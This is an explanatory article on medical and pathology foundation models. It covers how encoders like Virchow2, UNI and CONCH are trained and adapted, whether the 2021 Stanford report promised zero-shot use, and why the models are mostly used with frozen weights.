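# Do Foundation Models Deliver Zero-Shot Use and Easy Adaptation in Medicine?

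## What is a foundation model, and how can one be adapted?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data, usually without labels, that people can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), introduced the term, and its leading examples included the language model GPT-3. Under the older approach, a team that wanted software to find cancer in images, for example, built a task-specific model. They collected images, paid experts to label them, and trained a network for that one purpose. The developers of a foundation model instead start with pretraining, which is general training done before anyone has picked a task. Users then fit the pretrained model to their own task. This step is called adaptation, and it can be anything from writing a sentence of instructions to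 retraining all of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network, often hundreds of millions of them).

This division of labour suits medicine for practical reasons. Expert labels are expensive, many diseases are rare, and pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, deals with thousands of possible diagnoses, far too many to train a separate model on labelled data for each. Developers have responded by building many foundation models. *A Survey on Computational Pathology Foundation Models* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 for pathology alone.

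### From a piece of tissue to a list of numbers

A pathology laboratory cuts tissue into thin sections, stains them and mounts them on glass slides. A scanner turns each slide into a whole-slide image, often with billions of pixels, and software cuts that image into small squares called tiles, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. A computer represents a tile of that size as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 50,176 pixels. Raw pixel values are a poor basis for comparing tissue, because rotating a breast biopsy tile or staining the tissue slightly darker changes nearly all of them but not the diagnosis.

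An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a more useful list of numbers, its embedding (researchers also speak of "features"). Virchow2, an encoder from the company Paige and Microsoft Research, divides the breast tile into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, passes them through 32 layers that relate each patch to the others, and returns 1,280 numbers, according to Paige's *Virchow2* model card. None of the 1,280 comes with a name such as "size of the nuclei". Their value lies in comparison: two tiles showing the same kind of tumour should get embeddings that lie close together, and a tile of healthy fat should land somewhere else. (Some studies list Virchow2 at 2,560 numbers. They follow the default recipe in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which appends the average of the patch outputs to the 1,280-number summary.)

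The encoder acquires this ability through self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the unlabelled data itself. *Virchow2* (Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues, 2024) describes two requirements that the training has to balance. For the first, alignment, software makes two altered views of one tile, such as different crops with shifted colours, and training adjusts the weights until the two embeddings lie close together. Alignment alone could be achieved by giving every tile the same embedding, which would be useless, so the second requirement, diversity, spreads the embeddings of different tiles apart. DINOv2, the training method behind both Virchow2 and another well-known encoder, UNI, also hides parts of the tile and trains the network to predict their representation from what remains visible.

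The choice of alterations matters because the encoder learns to ignore whatever they change. Tissue images can also cause problems for methods designed for ordinary photographs. One part of DINOv2's diversity term uses the logarithm of the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbour. As that distance approaches zero, the logarithm approaches minus infinity, so the embeddings of two nearly identical images are pushed apart extremely strongly. Near-duplicates are common in tissue, where the same pattern repeats across a slide, so Zimmermann and colleagues replaced this term with one that stays bounded for close pairs. They then trained Virchow2 on tiles from 3.1 million slides.

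### Three kinds of medical model

Virchow2 and UNI are image-only encoders, which take in pixels and output an embedding. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, trained UNI on about 100 million tiles from 100,426 slides. Newer encoders of this kind are bigger; the four that *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) compares have between 632 million and 1.1 billion weights. An image-only encoder can support a search for similar tiles in an archive without any labels, but it can't take text as input, and its training didn't link its embeddings to words such as "carcinoma". Chen and colleagues therefore placed zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled examples of the task, outside UNI's scope.

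Image-text encoders have a second encoder for text, and training places image and text embeddings in one shared space. It moves each image closer to its own caption and further from the captions of other images (*Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis*). PLIP learned from 208,414 image-text pairs, according to *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*. Many came from Twitter, where pathologists post images of cases with comments and hashtags. According to Stanford HAI, the Stanford researchers who built PLIP realised that these users were in effect labelling data. *A visual-language foundation model for computational pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CONCH, which used 1.17 million pairs from educational sources and research articles, and added a component that learns to write captions.

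General-purpose chat models that accept images, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer questions in sentences. Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) explain in *DALPHIN* that developers get this behaviour through instruction tuning, which is further training on images paired with written instructions. One chat model can cover very different specialties. For example, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) tests GPT-5 on brain imaging, tissue slides and mammograms.

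Only a model trained to connect text with images can follow a written task description. Image-text encoders and chat models can both do this, though to different degrees. CONCH, an image-text model with paired encoders, can rank a list of phrases by how well each fits the tile. A chat model can also take conditions, worked examples and follow-up questions. Image-only encoders lack this link to language, but developers can add it later. For example, PathChat, a chat model for pathology, joins the UNI encoder to the language model Llama 2, according to a table in *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies.

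### Five ways to adapt a model

Adaptation methods that change more of the system generally need more data, computing power and access.

Zero-shot use leaves the model unchanged. For the breast tile, a user of CONCH writes a phrase for each possible answer, such as "invasive ductal carcinoma of the breast" and "normal breast tissue". The text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and the tile gets the label whose embedding is closest in direction to the tile's own. Lu and colleagues found that combining several phrasings of each label generally improved the result, though they did not expect zero-shot classification to be accurate enough yet for most clinical uses. The method requires no labelled examples and only one pass of the tile through the model. Users can do this with a chat model through the provider's ordinary interface, but for an encoder they need the weights or a service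 that returns embeddings.

In-context learning also does not change the model's weights, but it adds labelled examples to the input. In *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, could tell tumour from normal tissue in image tiles of bowel tissue. Accuracy was 61.7% with no examples and 90% with ten example images of each class in the prompt. The test had only 60 tiles, so the confidence interval for the 90% figure runs from 81.7% to 96.7%. This method needs a handful of labelled images but no training or access to the weights. However, the model has to process all the example images again with every new question.

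Linear probing trains a simple classifier on top of the embeddings. The classifier computes the probability of tumour as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)), where z is the tile's embedding, w is a list of 1,280 trainable numbers and b is one more. Training sets these 1,281 numbers and leaves Virchow2's 632 million parameters unchanged. The user needs labelled examples for every class and the embedding of each tile, which the encoder has to compute only once. Training the classifier takes little compute. Ferber and colleagues trained 3,600 of them for comparison, on top of small image networks, and ran all their experiments on a single laptop.

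An encoder used as a frozen feature extractor keeps its weights fixed, and its embeddings are the input to a separately trained model. For a whole slide, that model is usually an aggregator, a small network that combines the embeddings of all the tiles into one prediction. Paige's model card for Virchow2 lists frozen feature extraction as the intended direct use and fine-tuning as a further option.

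LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small matrices to the network's existing layers and trains only those, leaving the original weights fixed. Unlike a linear probe, it changes the embedding of the breast tile, so it can in principle bring out a distinction that pretraining did not capture. LoRA requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights. It usually also requires a graphics processor, because the training signal has to pass back through the encoder, but it uses much less memory than retraining the whole model.

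Full fine-tuning continues training all the model's weights on the new task. With a standard optimiser at 32-bit precision, Virchow2's weights and the running totals kept for each weight during training take up about 10 gigabytes of memory before any images are loaded. Full fine-tuning requires access to the weights and enough labelled data to prevent overfitting, in which the network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* describes full fine-tuning as typically the best-performing method and the most computationally demanding. Its performance advantage might not hold on a small hospital dataset.

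### How to read the scores

Suppose a classifier gives each of ten tiles a tumour score between 0 and 1. The five tiles that contain tumour score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.15. The five healthy tiles score 0.75, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. To turn these scores into decisions, someone has to choose a cutoff and flag every tile above it.

| Score | What it measures | Cutoff 0.50 | Cutoff 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
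| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of tumour tiles flagged | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Specificity | Share of healthy tiles left unflagged | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of flagged tiles that contain tumour | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| AUROC | Share of tumour–healthy pairs in which the tumour tile scores higher | 19/25 = 0.76 | 19/25 = 0.76 |

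AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff varies. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because AUROC does not depend on the cutoff, it is convenient for comparing models but a weak guide to how one will behave in a clinic. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, for example, recomputing the embeddings with each encoder's official image preparation barely changed the internal scores but did change the hospital scores that depended on a cutoff.

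F1 also has a weakness, because it gives no credit for correctly identifying healthy cases. Lems and colleagues asked chat models whether the tissue in 300 cases showed a neoplasm, an abnormal growth that may be benign or malignant. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to report neoplasms that were not there, while GPT-5 tended to miss real ones. On the 115 cases that pathologists also read, Gemini's specificity was 35.7% lower than that of pathologists still in training, and GPT-5's sensitivity was 24.3% lower than theirs. Across all 300 cases, Gemini's F1 was still 9.6% higher than GPT-5's, partly because 224 of the cases were neoplasms. The two models did not differ significantly on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which does give credit for correct negative results. For tasks with more than two classes, many studies instead report balanced accuracy, the plain average of the sensitivity for each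 class.

Bommasani and colleagues described a foundation model as "itself incomplete", which suggests that training a classifier on top of a frozen model is adaptation as intended. Critics see this use of medical models as a broken promise, because each new task still needs its own labels and its own trained classifier. They disagree about whether the idea of one broadly trained model suits medicine badly or is sound but has been poorly executed so far.

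## What did the 2021 report promise?

More than 100 people wrote the 2021 Stanford report (Bommasani et al.), with separate groups responsible for its 26 sections. According to the introduction, not every contributor holds every view in the report. It contains a definition of foundation models, observations about existing models (mostly language models), hopes for fields such as healthcare, and warnings. Critics and enthusiasts have since quoted all of these as if they were one promise.

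### A definition without thresholds

The report's definition requires broad training data and adaptability to "a wide range of downstream tasks", but it sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on labelled examples or computing power. A pathology encoder that needs a separate classifier for each of 30 tasks therefore qualifies, even if training each classifier took thousands of labelled slides.

The report also explains the name "foundation model". It rejects "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" because neither term conveys that the models are unfinished and need adaptation. It describes a foundation as a "common basis from which many task-specific models are built". The overview adds that foundation models "generally should not be used directly", while the chapter on adaptation says only that adaptation is necessary for some applications. Adaptation includes writing a prompt, so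 a model can need adaptation without needing labelled data.

### What language models had already shown

Bommasani and colleagues used the word "emergence" for behaviour that arises from training without anyone building it in. Their main example was in-context learning in GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. GPT-3 could attempt a task from a written description alone, though its developers had neither specifically trained it to do so nor expected that it could. Bommasani and colleagues judged the results modestly, writing that GPT-3 did "a passable job" on many tasks.

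The 2021 report also described success with further training. Researchers adapted a single pretrained language model to each new task with relatively small amounts of labelled data, and on most language tasks the adapted model easily beat systems built for that task alone. On a New York school science exam, for example, the best system of 2018 scored 73.1%, and a year later an adapted foundation model scored 91.6%.

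Both findings were about text. The vision chapter was more cautious, describing foundation models for images as "nascent" compared with those for language. It reported that self-supervised models rivalled fully supervised ones at classifying images and detecting objects, and needed fewer labelled examples during adaptation. It mentioned "few-shot" learning, which uses a handful of examples, but never "zero-shot" use.

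Zero-shot image classification already existed. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text, was one of the three examples Bommasani and colleagues gave alongside their definition. Schneider (2022) noted in *Foundation models in brief* that CLIP matched systems trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, without training on any of those photographs. However, the report's vision section contains no prediction that zero-shot classification would work for medical images.

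### The hopes for healthcare

The healthcare chapter described how a foundation model could serve as a central store of medical knowledge that clinicians and researchers could query and update. Developers could adapt it to summarise patient visits, retrieve similar cases, suggest tests and treatments, answer patients' questions or match patients to clinical trials. Researchers might also use it to propose molecules for new drugs.

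The chapter's central claim about adaptation is that foundation models can be "efficiently adapted to various individual tasks", for example by fine-tuning or prompting. Part of the reasoning is that expert labels are expensive. The chapter does not estimate how many examples a new task would need. Its example of a medical image is a chest X-ray, and it does not discuss tissue slides.

The report listed several unsolved problems. Existing self-supervised models each handled one type of data, while a patient's record combines images, text and laboratory values. Training did not teach models to explain their predictions. For safety, a medical model would have to quantify its uncertainty or defer to an expert when unsure. It would also have to cope with new diseases and laboratory techniques, but the report described GPT-3's ability to go beyond its training data as in its infancy.

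### What adaptation would cost

The adaptation chapter is the most practical part of the report for a hospital. It lists three factors in choosing a method: computing budget, the amount of data for the task, and access to the model's gradients, which a training program uses to work out how to change each weight.

Bommasani and colleagues warned that retraining every weight of a very large model may take too much memory to be practical, and that keeping a separate copy for every task also takes a lot of storage. Lightweight methods avoid this by freezing most of the weights. The report calls training only the final layer, which is essentially linear probing, "perhaps the simplest approach". It also lists low-rank updates, the idea behind LoRA. Such methods sometimes performed about as well as full fine-tuning while changing 1,000 times fewer weights, though Bommasani and colleagues were unsure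 whether this would hold as models grew.

The 2021 report predicted that adapting a model to a task would mostly require labelled examples. Prompts were a partial exception, since one study had found that a well-designed prompt could be worth about 100 training examples.

The 2021 report noted that a company may let users see only a model's outputs, which leaves in-context learning as the way to adapt it. It warned that even with full access to such models, memory requirements "might preclude their direct fine-tuning for many organizations and institutions".

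That warning was mainly about models much larger than today's pathology encoders. The same calculation gives about 10 gigabytes for Virchow2 and about 2,800 for GPT-3. The chapter anticipated that many institutions would be unable to fine-tune the largest models, but that alone does not explain why so few people fine-tune pathology encoders.

The report also warned that broader pretraining is not always better. LegalBERT, a language model pretrained only on legal documents, beat the more broadly trained BERT on legal tasks. A vision model pretrained only on iNaturalist, a dataset of animal photographs, was a better starting point for fine-tuning than one pretrained on the same photographs plus 750,000 other images.

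The second warning is about changes in the data, such as those that occur when a model is used in another hospital. Bommasani and colleagues reported that adapted foundation models coped better with many such changes, but they did not consider the models a "panacea for robustness". They doubted that foundation models would fully solve spurious correlations, such as a staining colour that happens to go with a diagnosis in one hospital's slides.

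### How the promise grew in medicine

Later accounts often repeated the report's hopes without its conditions. Schneider, who aimed to summarize the Stanford report, wrote that foundation models might perform a variety of tasks "without adaptation of any parameters". The paper's summary table lists their performance on tasks they were not trained for as "medium to high", compared with "low" for earlier deep learning.

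The largest step came in April 2023, when *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new class of model called generalist medical AI. Leskovec co-authored this paper too. It predicted that these models would perform diverse tasks with "very little or no task-specific labelled data". Adapting one to a new task would be "as easy as describing the task in plain English", with no retraining. The models would also accept and produce any mix of images, text and laboratory results, and would reason with medical knowledge. The paper predicted that they would largely replace task-specific models.

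Their examples show how much they expected of in-context learning. A clinician could ask the model to measure the thickness of a gallbladder wall in an ultrasound image, even if it had not been trained to do so. A user could teach the model about an emerging infection by supplying the histories of ten earlier patients. A hospital with a new X-ray scanner could put a few sample images in the prompt instead of retraining the model. In Stanford University's *The promise* (2023), a news article about the paper, Moor predicted devices that could do "maybe a thousand tasks", including some that their developers had not anticipated.

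These were forecasts about future models, and Moor and colleagues said building one would take substantial advances. They acknowledged that researchers had seen in-context learning mainly in large language models, and that a generalist model might struggle with unfamiliar diseases. They also thought such models would be uniquely difficult to validate, because nobody can test in advance every task a user might invent. Leskovec told Stanford University that the biggest problem was verifying that a model is correct and not making things up.

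The paper also describes a much more modest use, in which some applications would feed a generalist model's internal numbers into "small specialist models that can be cheaply built for specific tasks". This is very close to using a frozen feature extractor, which is how people now use pathology encoders. The most ambitious forecast therefore included this kind of use, though only as one option among several.

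In pathology, claims of breadth began to appear in paper titles. In 2023, Chen and colleagues called UNI "general-purpose", a term the Stanford authors had considered and rejected. The title of the 2024 journal version combined it with "foundation model", as "Towards a general-purpose foundation model for computational pathology". The reference list of *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* includes PLUTO, a "pathology-universal transformer", and PathAsst, whose title describes a step "towards artificial general intelligence of pathology". Other titles promised readiness for patient care. The paper on the first Virchow model is titled *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*. *A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology* (2025) makes both claims but limits "universal" to diagnosis during surgery.

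Chen and colleagues wrote that UNI's training method gives useful embeddings "without the need for further finetuning with labeled data". That statement is about the encoder, and it doesn't mean that UNI can classify whole slides without labels. To classify slides, they computed UNI's embeddings once and then trained an aggregator on labelled slides for each task. Their most detailed task, which sorted slides into 108 cancer types, used 5,564 labelled slides, with at least 20 for each type.

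*Towards A Generalizable Pathology Foundation Model via Unified Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that earlier models did well on certain types of task but struggled with the full breadth of clinical work. It introduces GPFM, a model trained partly to reproduce what several existing expert models had learned. On the paper's benchmark, GPFM had an average rank of 1.6 and came first on 42 tasks. The runner-up, UNI, had an average rank of 3.7 and came first on 6. These ranks support the claim that GPFM is more general than its rivals, but they don't establish whether it is accurate enough for clinical use or how many labels it needs for a new task.

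Reviews have repeated the promise, some more strongly than others. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (2026) describes models that adapt to multiple diagnostic tasks with "minimal additional training". *Multimodal integration strategies for clinical application in oncology* says that foundation models "can be easily adapted to specific tasks through fine-tuning". *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* says that the core concept introduced at Stanford was to learn a "universal representation" from multimodal data. However, the 2021 definition doesn't require a model to be universal or to use more than one type of data.

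*AI-Driven Digital Pathology* goes further, saying that pathology foundation models provide an embedding space that supports zero-shot use, few-shot use and lightweight fine-tuning. It then reviews seven models, including UNI, even though Chen and colleagues had placed zero-shot classification outside UNI's scope.

### Does the 2021 text support the charge?

In *Beyond the Failures*, a critique of pathology foundation models, Tizhoosh (2025) argues that using these models as frozen feature extractors contradicts their founding premise. Tizhoosh attributes the promise of "zero-shot and easily fine-tuned adaptation across domains" to Bommasani and colleagues and to many later papers. The 2021 report partly supports this attribution.

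The report defines foundation models partly by their adaptability to many tasks, and it clearly hopes this will extend to medicine and law. The evidence that it promised zero-shot use is weaker. The definition does not mention zero-shot use, and the healthcare chapter lists prompting as a method without predicting that labelled examples would become unnecessary. The best evidence for Tizhoosh's reading is in the evaluation chapter, which expects the benefits of foundation models to often coincide with "few-shot or zero-shot capabilities". That chapter also predicts that tests for individual tasks could become smaller, because adaptation would need much less data. The law chapter raises the possibility of zero-shot document search.

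The phrase "easily fine-tuned" only partly describes what the 2021 report promised. Bommasani and colleagues expected adaptation to need relatively few labels, as it already did for language. But they did not expect fine-tuning to be easy on ordinary hardware, so they recommended considering lightweight methods. The use of frozen encoders therefore does not by itself show that the promise failed.

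The report's account of history gives Tizhoosh a better argument. The vision chapter describes an older routine in which researchers pretrained a network on labelled photographs and then adapted it to each new task. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that the underlying techniques were decades old, but announced a "paradigm shift" based largely on scale and on emergent abilities such as in-context learning. A medical model that offers only embeddings for a separately trained classifier fits the definition but has little of what made the announcement exciting. It may still improve considerably on the older routine, since pretraining without labels lets it learn from far more slides.

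### Three readings that experiments can test

The promise can be read in at least three ways. Suppose a laboratory that already uses an encoder to find breast cancer now wants to identify a rare subtype. On the weak reading, it can reuse the encoder and train a new classifier, however many labelled slides that takes. On the intermediate reading, it might need only a few dozen labelled slides instead of a thousand. On the strong reading, a pathologist describes the subtype or supplies a few examples in a prompt, and the model needs no further training.

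| Reading | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: one base serves many tasks | Use the same encoder for many tasks, with a new classifier for each | An encoder pretrained on everyday photographs does just as well |
| Intermediate: adaptation is cheap | Compare an adapted model with a task-specific one at 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled cases, and record the computing cost | The task-specific model does as well with equally few labels |
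| Strong: new tasks need little or no training | Give the model only a description or a few examples, and compare it with a trained classifier | Its accuracy is far lower than the classifier's |

The 2021 definition implies only the weak reading. The report's observations about language and its stated hopes for healthcare support the intermediate one. Its discussion of GPT-3 gives some support to the strong reading, but the strong reading as a general expectation for medicine comes from Moor and colleagues. Their prediction that generalist models would largely replace task-specific ones also requires accuracy at least close to that of the models being replaced, which none of the three readings guarantees.

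A fair test has to count everything that went into adapting the model. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that this includes the data used to choose a method as well as the data used for training. If a researcher tries 20 phrasings of a prompt on 200 labelled tiles and reports the best one, the result depends on those 200 labels, even though the model's weights have not changed. They also wanted evaluations to record how much access to the model each method needs.

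## Why are pathology models mostly used with frozen weights?

Slides are too large for most laboratories to train an encoder on every tile at once, and each slide usually comes with a single label. Freezing the encoder makes both problems manageable, because the laboratory runs it over each slide once and then trains only the small aggregator. Researchers disagree about whether this is a compromise forced by hardware or a good design in its own right.

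### From a slide to a prediction

Suppose a laboratory wants software to decide whether a breast slide contains tumour. Once the slide has been scanned, software finds the tissue, discards the empty background and cuts the rest into square tiles. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2024) used tiles covering 256 micrometres of tissue on each side. The encoder turns each tile separately into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Software saves the embeddings as a table with one row per tile and one column for each number.

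Ready-made programs such as TRIDENT handle these steps. *MOSAIC* (2026), which compares many encoders, and *PathReportEval* (2026), a benchmark for computer-written pathology reports, both used TRIDENT to prepare their slides. A laboratory that switches encoders always has to recompute the embeddings, and it may also have to cut its slides again because tile size varies between encoders (CONCH v1.5 takes 512 by 512 pixels).

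The last step is to train the aggregator. The pathologist reports that the slide contains tumour but not which tiles show it. Learning from labels of this kind is called multiple instance learning. In its basic form, a slide counts as positive if at least one of its tiles is positive.

The usual aggregator comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. It computes a weighted average of the tile embeddings:

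z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

Here hₖ is the embedding of tile k, aₖ is the weight given to that tile (its "attention"), and z is the resulting embedding of the whole slide. The weights come from a second formula:

aₖ = exp(w · tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w · tanh(Vhⱼ))

V is a table of trainable numbers with L rows and, for Virchow2, 1,280 columns. Multiplying it by a tile's embedding gives L new numbers, and tanh maps each one to between −1 and 1. The list w holds another L trainable numbers, which combine these values into one score for the tile. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tiles j makes the weights add up to 1. A linear classifier then turns z into a probability of tumour.

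For example, suppose that tumour fills 100 of a slide's 10,000 tiles and that each tumour tile scores 5 points higher than each healthy one. Each tumour tile then gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a healthy tile. Together, the tumour tiles receive about 60% of the total weight, compared with 1% in a plain average.

Ilse and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 for L and found only minor differences. With 128, the aggregator and its classifier have 165,249 trainable numbers, while Virchow2 has nearly 4,000 times as many. Ilse and colleagues also proposed a "gated" version, which multiplies each tanh value by a second trainable value between 0 and 1. This lets the aggregator learn more complex patterns, because tanh is close to a straight line for small inputs.

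Neither version uses the tiles' positions, so shuffling the tiles would not change the prediction. Other aggregators relate the tiles to one another. Neidlinger and colleagues mainly used one of these, a small transformer, but its average AUROC was only 0.01 higher than the attention formula's.

Ilse and colleagues designed the formula so that the training signal could flow from the slide's label through the aggregator and into the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings. The encoder therefore doesn't have to be frozen. But when a laboratory trains on saved embeddings, the signal stops at the aggregator, so the encoder's weights don't change.

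### Storage and memory

*Revisiting End-to-End Learning with Slide-level Supervision in Computational Pathology* (Tang, Oin and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000 as a typical number of tiles for breast cancer slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. At 1,280 numbers per tile and 4 bytes per number, the embeddings of one such slide take up 51 megabytes, so the embeddings of 1,000 slides would fit on a laptop. The uncompressed pixels of the same tiles take up about 1.5 gigabytes per slide.

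Full fine-tuning needs much more memory. The roughly 10 gigabytes for an encoder of Virchow2's size break down as follows, at 4 bytes per number and with a common optimiser called Adam:

| Held in memory | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 633 million | 2.5 GB |
| Gradients | 633 million | 2.5 GB |
| Adam's two running averages for each weight | 1,266 million | 5.1 GB |
| Total before any images | 2,532 million | 10.1 GB |

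A single modern graphics card can hold this. Activations, the outputs of the network's layers for each tile, take more memory. Software that only computes embeddings can delete a layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. Training has to keep these outputs because it needs them to calculate how to change each layer's weights.

In *Beyond Multiple Instance Learning*, Campanella, Fluder and colleagues (2024) measured how many tiles fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 graphics card. For a ViT-base encoder, which has about 86 million weights, the limit was 528 tiles. The weights, gradients and running averages take up only about 1.4 gigabytes, so each tile must use roughly 150 megabytes. A slide with 10,000 tiles would need about 1.5 terabytes.

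Storing some values with 16 bits instead of 32 raised the limit to 728 tiles, but Campanella and colleagues calculated that the largest slide in a hospital-wide collection, with 50,578 tiles, would still require 70 of these cards. Bigger encoders leave room for fewer tiles. *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (Kumar, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three encoders on one H100, which could fit 300 tiles per slide for UNI, 100 for GigaPath and 75 for H-Optimus-0.

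LoRA solves only part of this problem. *A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology*, which presents the model CRISP, used LoRA to adapt Virchow2 to slides of frozen tissue. It trained 2 million weights, or 0.3% of the total. This cuts the memory for gradients and running averages from 7.6 gigabytes to about 24 megabytes, but training still has to keep many of the activations in memory.

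### Ways around the memory limit

The simplest workaround is to train on a random sample of each slide's tiles, but the sample may not match the slide's label. If 1% of a slide's 10,000 tiles contain tumour, a random sample of 75 has a 47% chance of containing none, yet training will still treat the sample as tumour. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on predicting a gene mutation in bladder cancer, H-Optimus-0's validation AUROC rose from 0.853 with 25 tiles per slide to 0.876 with 50 and 0.896 with 75. It was still rising at 75 tiles, but the GPU did not have enough memory for more.

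*Dynamic Residual Encoding with Slide-Level Contrastive Learning* (Kan, 2025) combines fresh and saved embeddings. In each training step, the encoder processes a sample of the slide's tiles, and a memory bank supplies older embeddings for others. Another method, streaming, processes a large image piece by piece and recomputes activations as needed during training. According to Campanella and colleagues, streaming is several times slower than ordinary training and does not work with the transformer encoders used in most pathology foundation models.

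Besides the memory problem, training the encoder together with the aggregator is difficult because the training signal that reaches each tile's embedding is proportional to the tile's attention weight. The encoder therefore learns almost nothing from tiles with weights near zero. Early in training, the aggregator may concentrate on uninformative tiles. Tang and colleagues argue that the encoder then adapts to those tiles, which makes the next round of attention worse. When they trained ResNet-18, a small network, together with the standard attention aggregator to distinguish types of breast cancer, the AUROC was 0.892. It was 0.940 with an aggregator designed to spread attention more widely.

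### How common is frozen use?

Researchers agree that freezing the weights is the norm. Tang and colleagues call saved embeddings plus an aggregator "the dominant paradigm", and Kumar and colleagues say existing methods typically use foundation models as fixed feature extractors. Xiong, Chen and Sung (2025) reviewed 27 papers in *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model*. They write that the encoder "usually remains frozen" and attribute this to limited graphics memory.

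The claim that pathology models are mostly used with frozen weights rests on an informed and widely shared impression, since nobody appears to have counted how many research groups or hospitals freeze their encoders. Reviews of "adaptation" do not resolve this, partly because the word has several meanings. In Li and colleagues' survey, for instance, "adaptation strategies" are ways of adjusting pretraining methods developed for ordinary photographs so that they suit pathology.

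Some developers even build new foundation models on top of frozen ones. Xiong and colleagues report that TITAN, which produces one embedding for a whole slide, was trained on saved tile embeddings from CONCH v1.5, a model built on UNI.

Benchmarks probably reinforce the use of frozen weights. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models on 16 sets of tiles and ran most of its tests on embeddings computed in advance. Computing the embeddings took an average of 74 minutes per dataset on one graphics card, and some later tests needed no graphics card. Two other public benchmarks, Patho-Bench and PathBench, also mainly score frozen features. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to build an encoder that works well frozen, whether or not it fine-tunes well.

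### What frozen encoders can do

In one of the largest tests of frozen encoders, Neidlinger and colleagues compared 19 foundation models on 31 tasks, using 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients with lung, bowel, stomach or breast cancer. They trained five aggregators for every model and task, 2,945 in total, on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested them on patients from other collections. None of the foundation models had been pretrained on the test slides.

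CONCH and Virchow2 had the highest average AUROC:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | CONCH | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible features, such as the type of lung cancer | 5 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Biomarkers, such as gene mutations | 19 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Prognosis, such as spread to lymph nodes | 7 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| All tasks | 31 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

CONCH averaged 0.711, UNI averaged 0.68, and PLIP, the lowest-scoring model, averaged 0.64. Some of these tasks are very hard, and the tissue may not contain enough information to do them well. Still, CONCH's average is modest, since random scores would give 0.5. Combining its embeddings with Virchow2's raised the average to 0.719.

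The experiment supports the weak reading of the 2021 promise, in which one model serves as the base for many tasks. Each of the 19 encoders produced embeddings that worked for at least some of the 31 tasks without retraining. But every task still needed its own labels and aggregators.

Neidlinger and colleagues also trained aggregators on only 300, 150 or 75 patients. All the models did worse with less training data, which the team describes as a weakness of current models, although scores changed little between 150 and 75 patients. With 300 patients, Virchow2 led on 8 tasks and PRISM on 7. With 150, PRISM led on 9 and Virchow2 on 6. With 75, CONCH led on 5, and PRISM and Virchow2 on 4 each. On tasks in which at most 15% of the training patients were positive, Prov-GigaPath had the highest average score at 0.74, followed by the original Virchow at 0.73 and CONCH at 0.72.

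These results don't show how many labels a foundation model saves, because the study did not include a task-specific network trained on the same 75, 150 and 300 patients. The study also did not test fine-tuned versions of the encoders.

PRISM may do well with few patients because its developers pretrained an aggregator as well as using a pretrained encoder, so the model had less to learn from the labelled slides. Neidlinger and colleagues found that pretrained aggregators helped only when labels were scarce. In *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026), however, models with pretrained aggregators were the best group on two public benchmarks, one of which involves distinguishing 30 types of brain tumour.

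### Freezing as a retreat

One explanation is that people freeze these models because they have no practical alternative. *CARE* (2026), which presents another whole-slide model, describes training directly on full-resolution slides as impractical. Labeled data is also limited. Tang and colleagues note that public datasets typically contain fewer than 1,000 slides, which is very few for adjusting hundreds of millions of weights.

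The drawback of freezing the weights is that the embedding is fixed before anyone has chosen a task. If a diagnosis depends on something the encoder learned to ignore during pretraining, such as a small shift in colour, the embedding may not record it, and no aggregator can then recover it. Xiong and colleagues also argue that training the encoder and the aggregator separately can leave the combined system stuck with a mediocre solution.

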